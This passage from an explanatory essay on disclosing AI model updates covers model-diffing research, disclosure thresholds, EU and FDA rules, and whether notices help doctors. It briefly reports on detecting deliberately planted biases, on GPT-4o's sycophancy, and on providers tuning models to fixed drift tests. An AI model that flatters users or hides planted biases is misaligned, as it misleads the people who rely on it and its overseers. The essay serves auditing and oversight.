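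Developers have access to more than a model's answers, so they can look for changes that the answers don't show. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a model and its retrained version give to every possible next word or word fragment. A model retrained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of unrelated text, although it never writes the word. In models with deliberately planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases without anyone looking for them specifically. Most of the biases still went undetected, and someone has to interpret the list of words.

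Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of models with different designs. Their tool sorts features into those specific to one model, those specific to the other, and those both share. One difference it found was a mechanism in an OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the tool found more of the real differences than standard versions did, but it usually raised more false alarms too.

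Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, since missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one. They suggest that diffing could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, although they did not test this. A developer's own auditors can investigate many false alarms, but a doctor who was notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices.

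### How large a change is worth reporting?

A provider that reports every change will bury the important ones, while one that reports nothing leaves users with outdated mental models. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Let m(t) be a list of measurements of the system at time t, Δ the distance between two such lists, and ε the largest distance that users can safely ignore. If the system went into use at t₀ and the provider updates it at t₁, the provider should tell users when

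Δ(m(t₀), m(t₁)) > ε.

Suppose the list for the stroke system has two entries, its accuracy and the share of patients over 75 whom it recommends transferring. An update raises accuracy from 0.92 to 0.93 and the transfer share from 0.30 to 0.42. The distance is 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13, so if ε is 0.10, the provider has to disclose the update. If the list had included only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01, and the rule would not have required the provider to tell the doctors about the rise in transfers.

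The version used for comparison also matters. Suppose a third version brings the transfer rate back to 0.30 and accuracy to 0.92. Its distance from the original version is zero, so the rule requires no notice, although the doctors have spent months getting used to the higher rate. Comparing each version with the last one users heard about would fix this and would still catch a series of small changes that add up to a large one.

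Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a dangerous new ability | Repeat the safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, routing rule or tool | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

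The component trigger works even when the developer misjudges a change. Anthropic's tests did not reveal that a line it added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 would harm code quality. A rule based on those tests would not have required notice, but a rule based on components would have, because the prompt had changed.

Notifying users whenever a component changes would produce many notices about changes that make no difference to most of them. Component changes therefore belong in a log that developers and auditors can search when something seems wrong. The system should interrupt a doctor only when measurements show a change in the recommendations she sees.

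No one has a reliable way to set thresholds. Chishti and colleagues warn that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms and lenient ones may hide serious failures. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations.

Providers might also adjust their models to the test. If regulators measure drift with a fixed set of prompts, a company could keep its answers to those prompts stable while the model changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they expect this only to reduce the problem. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule has a similar weakness, since the provider helps choose what to measure. They would at least have the provider document its decision not to disclose an update, so that others can review it.

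### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, whose intended uses affect people's safety or rights. The Act uses the term "substantial modifications" for the changes described earlier that require a new assessment. An unplanned change to the training data or to the procedure for overriding the system can count as one if it affects compliance. Ferrario and Hatherley note that the Act also regulates many smaller changes. For example, providers must record new software versions in their technical documentation.

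Organizations that use a high-risk system learn about it mainly from its instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires these to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the first assessment. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and override it. A hospital should therefore know what range of changes to expect. But a provider can meet both requirements without telling the doctor on duty that one of those changes happened last night. Ferrario and Hatherley conclude that the Act is too coarse to solve update opacity on its own.

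The U.S. Food and Drug Administration allows makers of medical devices to use a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make to an AI model and the methods they will use to keep the device safe and effective. Makers also monitor how the device performs in real use.

The statute behind these plans allows the FDA to require labeling that supports safe use of the device as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. These requirements could give doctors useful information, but they don't guarantee a separate notice for every planned update that works as intended.

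The EU has separate documentation and monitoring rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on how much computing is used to modify a model. This makes some sense for retraining, but rewriting a system prompt requires almost no computing and can change every answer.

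### Whether notices improve oversight

The scorecard and the legal rules concern whether providers disclose changes, but there is little evidence on whether disclosure helps people catch errors. Regular users of the Civil War photograph site knew which results came from the new model and still formed conflicting theories about what was different. In the board-game experiment, people who received only a notice of each update ended up with worse agents than people who saw the most revealing demonstration, though the notice group also could not reject updates.

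A notice can also do harm by making people doubt correct answers. Suppose an update makes the stroke system wrong in two more cases out of every 100. If a notice leads doctors to catch both errors but also to overrule five correct recommendations, patients would probably be better off without the notice. A survey asking doctors whether they found the notice helpful would not detect this harm.

Hospitals could test notices much as the FAA's board tests training. They could randomly assign doctors to receive no notice, a notice that the model had changed, or a notice that named the affected patients and the direction of the change. All the doctors would then judge the same simulated cases with the updated system. Researchers would count the wrong recommendations each group accepted and the right ones it rejected. Some doctors should also get notices about updates that changed nothing important,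 because these would be the most common kind in ordinary use.
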